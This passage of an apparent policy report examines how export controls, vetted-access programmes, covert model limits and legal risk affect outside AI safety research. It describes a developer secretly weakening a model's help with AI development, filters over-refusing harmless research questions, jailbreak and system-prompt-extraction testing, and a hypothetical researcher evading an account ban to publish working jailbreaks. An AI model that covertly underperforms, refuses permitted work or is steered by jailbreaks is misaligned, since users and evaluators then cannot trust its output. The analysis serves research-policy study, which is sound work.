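| Activity | Would the letter have restricted it? |
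|---|---|
| A student on a visa types prompts into Fable 5 | Yes |
| The same student runs an automated test through the professor's account | Probably, because indirect use can also count |
| A US citizen runs the test and shares the answers with the student | Probably not, unless the answers themselves contain controlled technology |
| The postdoctoral researcher with a green card uses Fable 5 | No |
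| A student on a visa tests Opus 4.8 or a downloaded Qwen model | No |

The second row is based on a warning to businesses, published in the National Law Review, that a foreign employee might reach a restricted model through an internal tool or an automated agent without logging in to it. A university would have to check its shared accounts and testing software as well as its list of users.

The third row shows a partial workaround. R Street notes that the directive did not stop an American from querying the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner. This would work fairly well for a fixed set of 1,000 test questions, which an American could run overnight, but it would be slow and frustrating for red-teaming, where the tester chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

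Safety research is also more likely than most work to draw answers from a model that are themselves subject to export controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that testing a model's hacking or biological-weapons abilities could release controlled information to whoever runs the test. Evaluators design such tests to draw out this information. A successful test by a foreign student could therefore raise an export question even if the government had not restricted the model.

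The export regulations give universities some protection by exempting the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. But the exemption doesn't cover controlled technology that somebody else supplies for the research. A university could publish a paper about Fable 5 without a licence and still need one to let a foreign student use the model.

The exemption of 26 June would not have helped this laboratory either, because it covered only listed organisations and their "foreign national employees". Even if the university had been on the list, a doctoral student on a fellowship might not have counted as an employee.

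The article on foreign AI talent proposes a published, risk-based vetting scheme instead of a ban on all foreigners. It also cites a report in The Information that officials had considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but left this out of the executive order because of industry opposition. Vetting would be better than a ban for the six students, but a small research group can't spread the cost of a security office over thousands of staff as a company can. If vetting took several months, a visiting student might leave before it was finished.

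### What did researchers lose?

The most organised protest came from cybersecurity. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, arranged an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse the restrictions. They argued that cutting off the models could slow down people who find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

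Defenders had good reason to value models like these. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla's Firefox team had used the earlier Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had uncovered 22 security-sensitive bugs. These figures show what defenders can do with a strong model, but not how many flaws went unfixed in June. Estimating that would require knowing how many searches stopped and how many of those defenders later completed without any harm resulting.

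Cyber defence and AI safety research overlap, but the same restriction can affect them differently. If Fable 5 disappears, a Firefox engineer who uses it to find faults in the browser can switch to another model, though they may find fewer bugs. A safety researcher who is looking for faults in Fable 5 itself loses the model they are studying.

Scientists who only use AI were in much the same position as the engineer. A biologist who wanted help with data analysis could go back to Opus 4.8, which scored 45.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, compared with 53.3% for Fable 5. That is a real drop, but it probably made little difference to routine work such as tidying a spreadsheet. Fable 5 was already of limited use for research on building language models, because Anthropic had restricted its help with frontier AI development.

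There is very little evidence about how the restrictions affected AI safety research. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, criticized the process, telling Axios that "things feel very ad hoc", but this was not a report of a lost study. Interpretability groups outside Anthropic almost certainly lost nothing. Evaluators and red-teamers lost black-box access to Fable 5, but the model had been public for only three days, so few of them could have been far into a project.

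Some outside testing had also finished before the launch. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. The shutdown mainly affected researchers who had no access before release, the people broad public access is supposed to bring in.

Anthropic's foreign employees were also cut off from the company's best models, and some of them presumably work on safety. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions estimates that foreigners make up between 30% and 70% of Anthropic's staff. It warns that a long ban would slow research at the company, which is plausible, but the range is too wide to estimate by how much.

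Nobody seems to have counted the safety projects that stopped, the university groups that had started using Fable 5, or the experiments that researchers moved to other models. It would also be hard to tell whether foreign researchers suffered more than Americans, because Anthropic cut off both.

### How much can 18 days reveal about a lasting rule?

The interruption lasted under three weeks, about 1% of a five-year doctorate, and a student could spend that time writing up earlier results or testing another model. Anthropic said from the start that it was trying to restore access as soon as possible, so researchers had little reason to change their plans. A professor who expected a permanent ban would have had to decide whether to drop a topic or stop assigning it to foreign students.

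The June order also affected different people than a lasting rule would. With enough time, Anthropic could build a system to check nationality, or universities could check it themselves. American researchers would then get the model back, but many of their foreign colleagues would not.

In the imaginary laboratory, ten people each lost 18 days of access during the shutdown, or 180 person-days in total. Under a lasting rule that excluded only the six students on visas, those students would lose 2,190 person-days in the first year, about 12 times as much. These figures measure lost access rather than lost research, since the students could work on other models and their American colleagues could run some tests for them. Still, using the June figures to estimate the effects of a lasting rule would understate the loss to foreign students and overstate the loss to Americans.

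A lasting rule might have its largest effects by changing where researchers work and which suppliers customers choose. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicts that the order will persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that he feared customers would turn from American to Chinese suppliers. Andrew Ng, who sits on Amazon's board, argues in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that the episode is already speeding up efforts by businesses and governments to find AI that nobody else can switch off.

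Researchers could test parts of these predictions. If outside safety groups had become wary of American closed models, a larger share of their 2027 papers would use open-weight ones. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the June order from those of price and of rapid improvement in Chinese models.

### Do later export rules reach universities?

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to export such chips, or transfer them within a country, if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies "significant" computing power. These companies, or their parent companies, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

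The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip like those in the earlier university example, which performs 10^15 operations per second, scores about 16,000 if each operation uses 16 bits. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

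The university's 64 chips come to about a twelfth of that. More importantly, a university that uses its own chips for its own research isn't supplying a Chinese company. A Chinese student at an American university doesn't trigger the rule either, because the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, not the user's nationality. A university would have more reason for concern if it ran a very large computing centre and rented much of it to Chinese firms.

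Universities in some other countries are more exposed, because the same rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the US, but a university in Singapore wouldn't qualify, so its supplier would presumably need a licence. Researchers in Singapore did the work on Llama-2's safety layers described earlier. A group like theirs could find it harder to get new hardware, even though nobody has restricted the models it studies.

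The November rule also formally repeals most of the January 2025 export rule, including its control on closed-model weights. This removes one obstacle for companies that want to share such weights with foreign universities. But Lutnick's June letter didn't rely on that control, and the 30 June settlement applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the department could still try to restrict another model by sending its developer a similar letter.

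## Who gets access when the strongest models are reserved for approved users?

Under approved-user access, which companies often call trusted access, a developer vets people or organisations before giving them a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards. Even without the June export controls, only organisations that Anthropic had approved could use Mythos 5, and OpenAI runs similar programmes. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how these programmes let the two companies help decide which cyber defenders get the strongest tools. The companies have similar power over which outside safety researchers get them.

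### How does a company approve a user?

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is for security professionals whose legitimate work triggers Claude's filters. An organisation applies once for all its staff, describing its security work, proving its identity and confirming that it meets certain security standards. Independent researchers can apply as individuals. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days.

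Approval covers security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Working on a customer's systems requires separate approval, and Anthropic's normal usage policy still applies. By default, Anthropic keeps data from approved users to check for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access.

Individuals can get only Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest tier. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access or for Specialized Access, the top tier. Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the US government, so access at that tier is not purely a matter of company policy.

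Anthropic may refuse organisations whose main business isn't defensive security or whose identity it can't confirm. It is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access. These criteria are reasonable, but applicants would struggle to predict a decision from them. Anthropic's programme page also doesn't describe a way to appeal, which was one of RUSI's concerns about access tiers.

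### Does AI safety research qualify?

| Programme | Who can get in | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Organisations whose software many people depend on | Finding and fixing software flaws |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams, and individuals at the lowest tier | Defensive security work |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Biological research and development |
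| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted security specialists | Cybersecurity |
| OpenAI's life-science programme | Selected institutions with service agreements | Beneficial work in the life sciences |

On paper, OpenAI's life-science programme is harder for a small group to enter than the other company's biology programme, because an institution must already have a contract with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company also considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls.

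None of Anthropic's three programmes lists AI safety research as a purpose. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) came closest in June by including "safety testers" among the priorities for future expansion, but it did not specify whether this meant people who test AI models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still offers that newer model only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

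The name "Red Team Access" could mislead AI researchers. In cybersecurity, a red team attacks computer systems, not AI models, with the owner's permission. A university group that wants to measure how much Mythos could help a hacker might qualify, since it could run the tests on its own network, but a group studying whether Mythos lies to users probably wouldn't.

The effect of this exclusion depends on the research. Like the original pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. A researcher who studies sycophancy or political bias can therefore use Fable and lose very little.

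The difference is much larger for someone who wants to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed. When Anthropic tested the original Fable 5 on offensive hacking tasks, the filters stopped it from making any progress. An outside evaluator who ran the same tests on the public model would learn about the filters but almost nothing about the model's underlying hacking ability. To measure that ability, the evaluator needs Mythos, which requires approval.

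Even approved users normally get only black-box access. The programmes change which requests the model will answer but don't let users inspect its activations, so they don't help with interpretability research.

### Why did Fable 5's limits on AI research cause a dispute?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it announced filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). When a filter caught a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and Anthropic told the user.

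Another limit made Fable 5 give weaker help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure that trains large language models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers found the limit within hours.

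*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage in full. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic could change the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activations or use a lightly retrained version. Anthropic was mainly concerned that Fable might speed up developers who would build equally dangerous models without equal safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the company expected the developers it worried about most to ignore those terms.

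Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That sounds tiny, but it could still be a lot for the organisations concerned. Suppose exactly 0.1% of organisations were affected, and each sent an average amount of traffic:

0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

Anthropic would then have weakened Claude's responses to almost a third of the requests from organisations that build AI models. These organisations probably use Claude more than average, which would reduce the share. If they sent ten times the average number of requests, the share would be 3%.

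Critics objected to both the limit and the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who runs the nonprofit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the limit would increase its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

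Much of the work of outside safety researchers resembles ordinary AI development, so it can be hard for them to tell whether the limit applies. A group that trains a small model to be honest may use the same kind of code as a company training a product. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes asking many friends in safety research whether their work would trigger the limit. Almost none could tell, and they were very hesitant to use Fable, though they didn't report dropping any research. These were one person's conversations over a single day, but they show how uncertainty about a rule can affect people it may not cover.

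Hidden limits also make experiments unreliable. Suppose an evaluator gives Fable 1,000 machine-learning tasks, and the model at full strength would solve 60% of them. If Anthropic secretly weakens it on 200 tasks and halves its success rate there, the evaluator gets:

(800 × 60% + 200 × 30%) ÷ 1,000 = 54%

If the limit were visible, the evaluator could set those 200 tasks aside and report an accurate result for the other 800, but when it's hidden, the evaluator doesn't know that 54% is too low. This is especially awkward for people who study sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can, because they couldn't tell whether the model or its developer had caused a poor result.

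### What did Anthropic change?

Anthropic dropped the secrecy a day after the launch. WIRED's Maxwell Zeff broke the news, and Anthropic told him, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and Anthropic would tell the user each time. Developers using the API would also get a reason for the refusal.

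Anthropic explained that a visible filter takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden filter could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests, which let the company release Fable sooner. Hiding a filter does make it harder to attack. An automated attack on a visible filter can try thousands of prompts and learn from each warning, but if a hidden filter only makes the model slightly worse, the attacker can't easily tell which attempts worked. Still, Anthropic used visible filters for hacking and biological weapons, where an attacker who got through could do more immediate damage.

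The visible filter caught more harmless requests, as Anthropic had warned. One user reported that it flagged a question about why few people had followed up on a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. Another was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint when Opus 4.8 took over. That user thought the work was still good and wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message.

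The limit itself stayed, though Willison, a software developer, wanted Anthropic to drop it entirely. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, was sad to lose help from the newest models but had expected such restrictions eventually. He lost more trust over the secrecy than over the restriction. With a visible limit, he could at least test Fable on his own work to find out where he was restricted.

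Lambert also proposed that Anthropic verify the identity of academics and nonprofit researchers and give them a version without these safeguards. He argued that science depends on many independent people testing each other's ideas, which can't happen if only a few companies have the best tools. Anthropic has since created programmes like this for cybersecurity and biology, but neither covers AI research. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published when it released the model in September, announced about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber filters in its coding tool and 85% fewer false alarms on basic biology and medical questions. It announced no change to the limits on AI development.

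The hidden version can't have done much direct harm to research, because it lasted three days at most before the export directive took Fable 5 offline on 12 June. The loss of trust may last longer, since outsiders can't easily check whether a company is secretly weakening a model in some other area. In Anthropic's defence, it did disclose the policy, though in a place where few customers would look. A less candid company could have adopted the same policy without telling anyone.

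### Why did the UK's AI Security Institute lose early access?

Even a government body with a strong record can lose its place among approved testers. The UK's AI Security Institute had no early access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026. Kelly reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, it was also at risk of losing early access to Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

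Politico's sources attributed the later decision to a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted US authorities to test the models before foreign partners did. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond when Kelly's publication, ITPro, asked them to confirm the report.

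The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a different explanation for its lack of access to Mythos 5.1. He told the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Anthropic also said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to include international partners. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it hadn't lost access to every new model.

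If the policy is only that American officials go first, the institute might face only a delay, but that delay could still prevent it from testing models before release. If a company launches a model as soon as the American tests finish, British testers can examine it only after the public has it.

The UK institute's work on Fable 5 shows what testing might miss without it. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, which gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Other external red-teamers found none that worked on long tasks. The institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak despite having only a brief testing period. It had also published a method that could find universal jailbreaks for earlier Anthropic safeguards.

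This is only one case, and it involved progress toward a jailbreak, not a finished one. But it suggests that the number of testers or hours is a poor guide to how thorough the testing was. Removing one unusually skilled team could matter more than removing several ordinary ones. As LBC reported, Washington reversed course in October.

### What do the companies' offers to academics provide?

The companies have restricted some models but given many scientists free or cheaper access to others. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which it plans to extend to 100,000 scientists through 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists*, the first 10,000 places went to institutions that include the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École Normale Supérieure in France. Selected faculty and postdoctoral researchers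 get roughly what a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription provides, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, OpenAI's best public model at the time.

Computer science is one of the eligible fields, so some AI safety researchers could presumably get access. Doctoral students can't apply, but each participant can invite up to four collaborators from the same institution. An independent researcher without a university post would have no obvious way to get access.

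The programme saves scientists money but mostly doesn't change what they can access. It mainly offers the chat product that anyone can buy, with higher usage limits, and OpenAI does not share the model weights. A safety group could use ChatGPT to write code or analyse data, but would still need an API to run large automated tests.

Anthropic's AI for Science programme does offer API access. It gives successful applicants up to $20,000 in credits for six months. At Fable 5.1's prices, a test question with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output costs six cents:

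(1,000 × $10 + 1,000 × $50) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.06

The full grant would pay for about 333,000 such questions, plenty for most studies of how a model answers. Agents cost far more to run because they may work for hours on one task. At $20 per run, the grant would cover 1,000 runs, or 100 tasks repeated ten times each. The grant would help students like the one who complained to Bucknall and Trager about the cost of API experiments.

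Anthropic's AI for Science program is mainly for biology and other life sciences, and applicants must belong to a research institution. Under the official rules, Anthropic checks each proposal for biosecurity risks and selects the winners, and its decisions are final. It doesn't send individual replies to applicants it turns down, so a safety researcher may never learn whether a proposal was rejected for its topic, its method or because others were stronger.

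| Offer | Level of access | Reported limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Chat product with higher limits | None |
| AI for Science | Black-box access through the API | None |
| Project Glasswing | A restricted model for cyber defence | Confidentiality at first, relaxed in May 2026 |

Anthropic at first required Project Glasswing participants to keep their discoveries confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. That rule would have been a serious problem for researchers, who need to publish. Critics also warned that smaller organisations might remain exposed to flaws participants already knew about. In May, Anthropic began allowing partners to share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with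 others* (2026). They still had to follow responsible disclosure practices, which generally means giving a software maker time to fix a flaw before describing it in public, as many security researchers already do.

### What are the benefits and costs of vetting?

The best argument for vetting is that it lets some people use a model that would be too dangerous to give to everyone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April, two months before it had safeguards that it considered strong enough for a public release. Anthropic reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in that time. If Anthropic could only have released the model to everyone or to nobody, either criminals would have had it too or those flaws would have stayed hidden for longer. By the same reasoning, a safety evaluator could study a model that answers every dangerous question, as long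 as the developer knew who the evaluator was and could end the access.

Vetted groups are small, however. By June, Anthropic had invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, to join Glasswing. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need advanced cyber tools. If that means at least 200,000, the first 200 partners were no more than 0.1% of them. Anthropic plans to admit many more, and it chose the early partners because attacks on their software could affect so many people. That is a sensible priority for cyber defence but would be a poor way to choose safety researchers, because a two-person team can find an important flaw in a model without maintaining any software that the public depends on.

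Vetting also favours large institutions in less deliberate ways. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier of the Cyber Verification Program requires phishing-resistant login methods, and users must stop relying on API keys. A university with a security office can arrange this much more easily than a small nonprofit. An institution also has a legal identity, an official website and perhaps an existing contract, which make it easier to verify. Each requirement makes misuse less likely, but together they exclude some people who might examine a model differently.

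A more serious problem is that the company chooses who gets to examine its own product. Researchers who need Anthropic's approval for future projects have a reason to soften their criticism, even if Anthropic would never punish them for it. If Anthropic did reject an applicant for being too critical, outsiders would struggle to tell that from a security decision. Lambert criticised Anthropic harshly, but he didn't claim that it had restricted him because of his views. The way the programmes work creates a conflict of interest, but showing that Anthropic had retaliated against anyone would require separate evidence.

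One solution is for public regulators or national AI safety institutes, rather than AI companies, to decide who gets access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that they run three tiers of access. Anyone could use the weakest models. Researchers, including those who work on safety and alignment, would register and identify themselves to use stronger ones. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, but auditors and red-teamers would get structured access to both upper tiers. This would make safety research a recognised reason for access, which Anthropic's current programmes don't do.

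No data supports the proposal, and public bodies have interests too. The US government already helps to review applicants for Anthropic's top tier, and it reportedly asked for the delay that affected the UK institute. A regulator would remove the company's conflict of interest but might favour researchers from its own country. Published criteria, written reasons for refusal and an independent appeal would help whether a company or a government decided.

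### Are researchers switching to open-weight models?

Measuring how much vetting favours large institutions requires figures on who applied and who was admitted. Anthropic has given the approximate number of organisations it admitted to Glasswing, but not how many asked to join and were not admitted. The most useful data would show approval rates by type of applicant and how long decisions took. Even those figures would leave out researchers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

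Evidence about researchers who switched to open-weight models is also thin. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French news article, reports the views of six security specialists. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, complained that the restricted models gave inconsistent answers and that their limits changed almost daily, even inside the approved-user programmes. He said this was pushing serious researchers towards open-weight models such as GLM. An anonymous researcher said that Anthropic's tools became almost useless outside its programme once they detected security work.

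Paolo Stagno of the security firm CrowdFense found the approval programmes patronising. He also prefers to look for flaws with local models because a cloud service could leak sensitive discoveries, so easier approval might not bring him back. The six specialists study software rather than AI models, so their choices are weak evidence about what AI safety researchers do.

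## Can researchers be punished for testing a model?

A company can punish outside researchers for testing its model, usually by closing their accounts. It could also sue them, though that is much less likely. The US Department of Justice has a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children can itself be a serious crime.

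Suppose a doctoral student at an American university wants to know how easily people can get a company's chatbot to write phishing emails, which trick readers into giving away their passwords. She opens an account, accepts the terms of service and starts a program to send 2,000 jailbreak prompts. The company suspends her account after 600. She opens another with a different credit card, finishes the experiment and publishes the results, including several prompts that worked.

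### Where does each risk come from?

The student probably breaks the company's terms when she sends the first jailbreak prompt. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other developers prohibited many tests of this kind. The company can close her account without going to court, and often without explaining why. She would then lose the phishing study and any other work that depends on the account, such as writing code for her thesis.

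If she breaks the terms, the company can also sue her for breach of contract. To win much money, it would normally have to prove that she caused it a loss, which is hard if she paid for her queries and nobody misused the results. The risk is greater if she publishes prompts that work, because the company could blame her for later attacks. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned customers that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". That clause wouldn't cover phishing prompts, but it could worry someone who studies whether the generator copies other people's work.

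The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, carries heavier penalties. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has, and it allows lawsuits and criminal charges. The company gave the student permission to use the chatbot, so it would have to argue that breaking the terms cancelled that permission. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2021, when it held in *Van Buren v. United States* that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database. But the Court left open whether a contract can ever set the limits of someone's access.

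The student's second account is riskier than her first, because by then the company has told her to stay out. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a business called Power Ventures had broken the CFAA by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A judge might be more sympathetic to an academic than to a business, but the student couldn't claim she thought she still had permission.

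The Department of Justice's 2022 policy makes prosecution unlikely if a researcher's work counts as security research, but it doesn't stop the company from suing. The policy applies to people who look for security flaws, and a phishing test fits that description much better than a test for political bias. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that studies of discrimination, inaccuracy or toxic language may fall outside protections written for security research.

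The fourth risk comes from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress was thinking of things like the encryption on a DVD. A chatbot runs on software that may be copyrighted too, so a company could argue that its filters are locks and that a jailbreak prompt breaks them. The US Copyright Office considered this argument in 2024 and mostly rejected it.

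### What would a safe harbour promise?

Longpre and his 22 co-authors asked AI companies to make two promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed the company's published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms that prohibited the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

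This would protect the student from legal action by the company, but the company could still close her account. Under the second promise, a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any it closed by mistake. It would offer independent review of research proposals and a way to appeal a suspension. It could not restrict a project merely because the results might hurt its interests.

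Both promises depend on who decides what counts as good faith. In early 2024, Anthropic and Meta already offered some legal protection to security researchers, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company that disliked the student's paper could therefore decide afterwards that she had not. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the company not have sole control over this decision.

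Researchers would have duties too. They would have to test only the systems the company had listed, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and report any flaw promptly. If they came across somebody's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period after reporting it, usually 90 days, and would not publish details if doing so was illegal.

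The student in the example broke at least one of these rules, because she published working prompts without telling the company first. A 90-day wait would give the company time to fix the problem, but the company may also change the model in that time, and other researchers would then be unable to check whether the prompts had worked. She could partly make up for this by keeping full records of the model's answers.

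### How strong is the evidence that researchers are afraid?

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't check how many suspensions there were or what the researchers had done.

The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors, who investigated whether Midjourney's images copied other people's work. Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. His case is well documented, but the bans made the project more expensive and annoying without causing him to abandon it.

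The study *Masterkey* provides better evidence of lost research because it shows which model the researchers wanted to test and how account suspensions limited them. They tested jailbreak prompts on several chatbots but left Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment, partly because it worked best in Chinese and partly because Baidu suspended their account after repeated attempts. They ran a smaller test on Ernie instead.

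The evidence that researchers fear punishment comes mainly from informal conversations among Longpre's co-authors and their colleagues. They described researchers who delayed projects, showed their findings only to close contacts, or chose safer subjects, such as harmful text instead of harmful images. The paper doesn't report how many people said each thing. Longpre's team acknowledges that it heard only from people who had chosen to do safety research, which leaves out anyone the risks had deterred entirely.

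That gap could make the chilling effect look smaller than it is. But many of the people in these conversations were asking companies to change their policies, so they may have had worse experiences than most safety researchers or paid more attention to the legal risks. The paper doesn't show which bias is larger.

There is also a good deal of evidence that researchers often test closed models without trouble. Academics have published jailbreaks of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard without reporting any suspension, and the *Masterkey* team tested four American chatbots without reporting an incident. Longpre and colleagues themselves say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Published papers are a biased sample too, because they leave out projects that researchers abandoned out of fear.

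Some researchers avoid the risk of suspension by testing open-weight models. According to Longpre and colleagues, Meta's Llama models were popular partly because researchers could attack a downloaded copy without risking their accounts. Fear of suspension may therefore affect which models researchers study more than how much research they do. This is still a loss for those who want to know how often a particular closed model fails.

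There is strong evidence that companies suspend researchers, but weak evidence about how much research this prevents. The evidence is even weaker on how much of the chilling effect comes from fear of the law, since losing an account would deter many people even if nobody could sue them. A survey could separate the fear of being sued from the fear of losing an account by asking a random sample of machine-learning researchers whether they had dropped a project, and whether a promise not to sue would have changed their minds.

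### Why did the Copyright Office refuse an exemption?

Every three years, the Copyright Office considers which activities to exempt from section 1201. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned it to let researchers bypass the safeguards of generative AI models to study bias. Supporters, including several of Longpre's co-authors, wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs too. The Department of Justice's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research. Opponents included groups that manage copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which worried that an exemption for AI might also cover disc players with AI features.

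The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption. The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the research was valuable and probably fair use, but that the companies' control over their own platforms, not section 1201, prevented it. The Register considered three things researchers do and concluded that section 1201 probably didn't prohibit any of them.

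| What the researcher does | Why it probably doesn't break section 1201 |
|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | She logs in with a valid password, so she hasn't broken the lock |
| Avoids limits on the number of queries by slowing down or switching internet addresses | Slowing down obeys the limit, and switching addresses doesn't get past an effective lock |
| Sends a jailbreak prompt | The system processes it in the same way as any other prompt |

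The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendation in a final rule that took effect on 28 October 2024 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, 2024).

The refusal helped researchers in some ways. The Register worried that an exemption could do harm by implying that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, whose authors took part in the campaign for the exemption, welcomed her reasoning. If a company threatens the student under section 1201, her lawyer can now quote the Copyright Office. But a court could still disagree, and the Register made clear that she wasn't approving of breaking a platform's terms. Her view of the second account also doesn't settle whether it breaks the CFAA.

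The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) disagreed about jailbreaks that extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that developers often give a chatbot and train it not to reveal. NTIA thought that a researcher who used such a jailbreak would be getting round a digital lock, so it supported an exemption. The disagreement affects research because an auditor might well want the system prompt, for example to learn whether the developer had told the chatbot to avoid a political subject.

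The two agencies also disagreed about the evidence that researchers were afraid. NTIA gave weight to academics' statements that section 1201 deterred them. The Register found these statements vague because nobody had named a study abandoned because of it. But she accepted the *Masterkey* and Midjourney cases as some evidence that account restrictions hindered research. Her decision is therefore a reason to doubt that copyright law has much of a chilling effect, but not that suspensions do.

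On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions in the next round into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due by 22 March 2027. The Office intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine again. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes a petition for the good-faith security research exemption, so that exemption should continue until October 2030.

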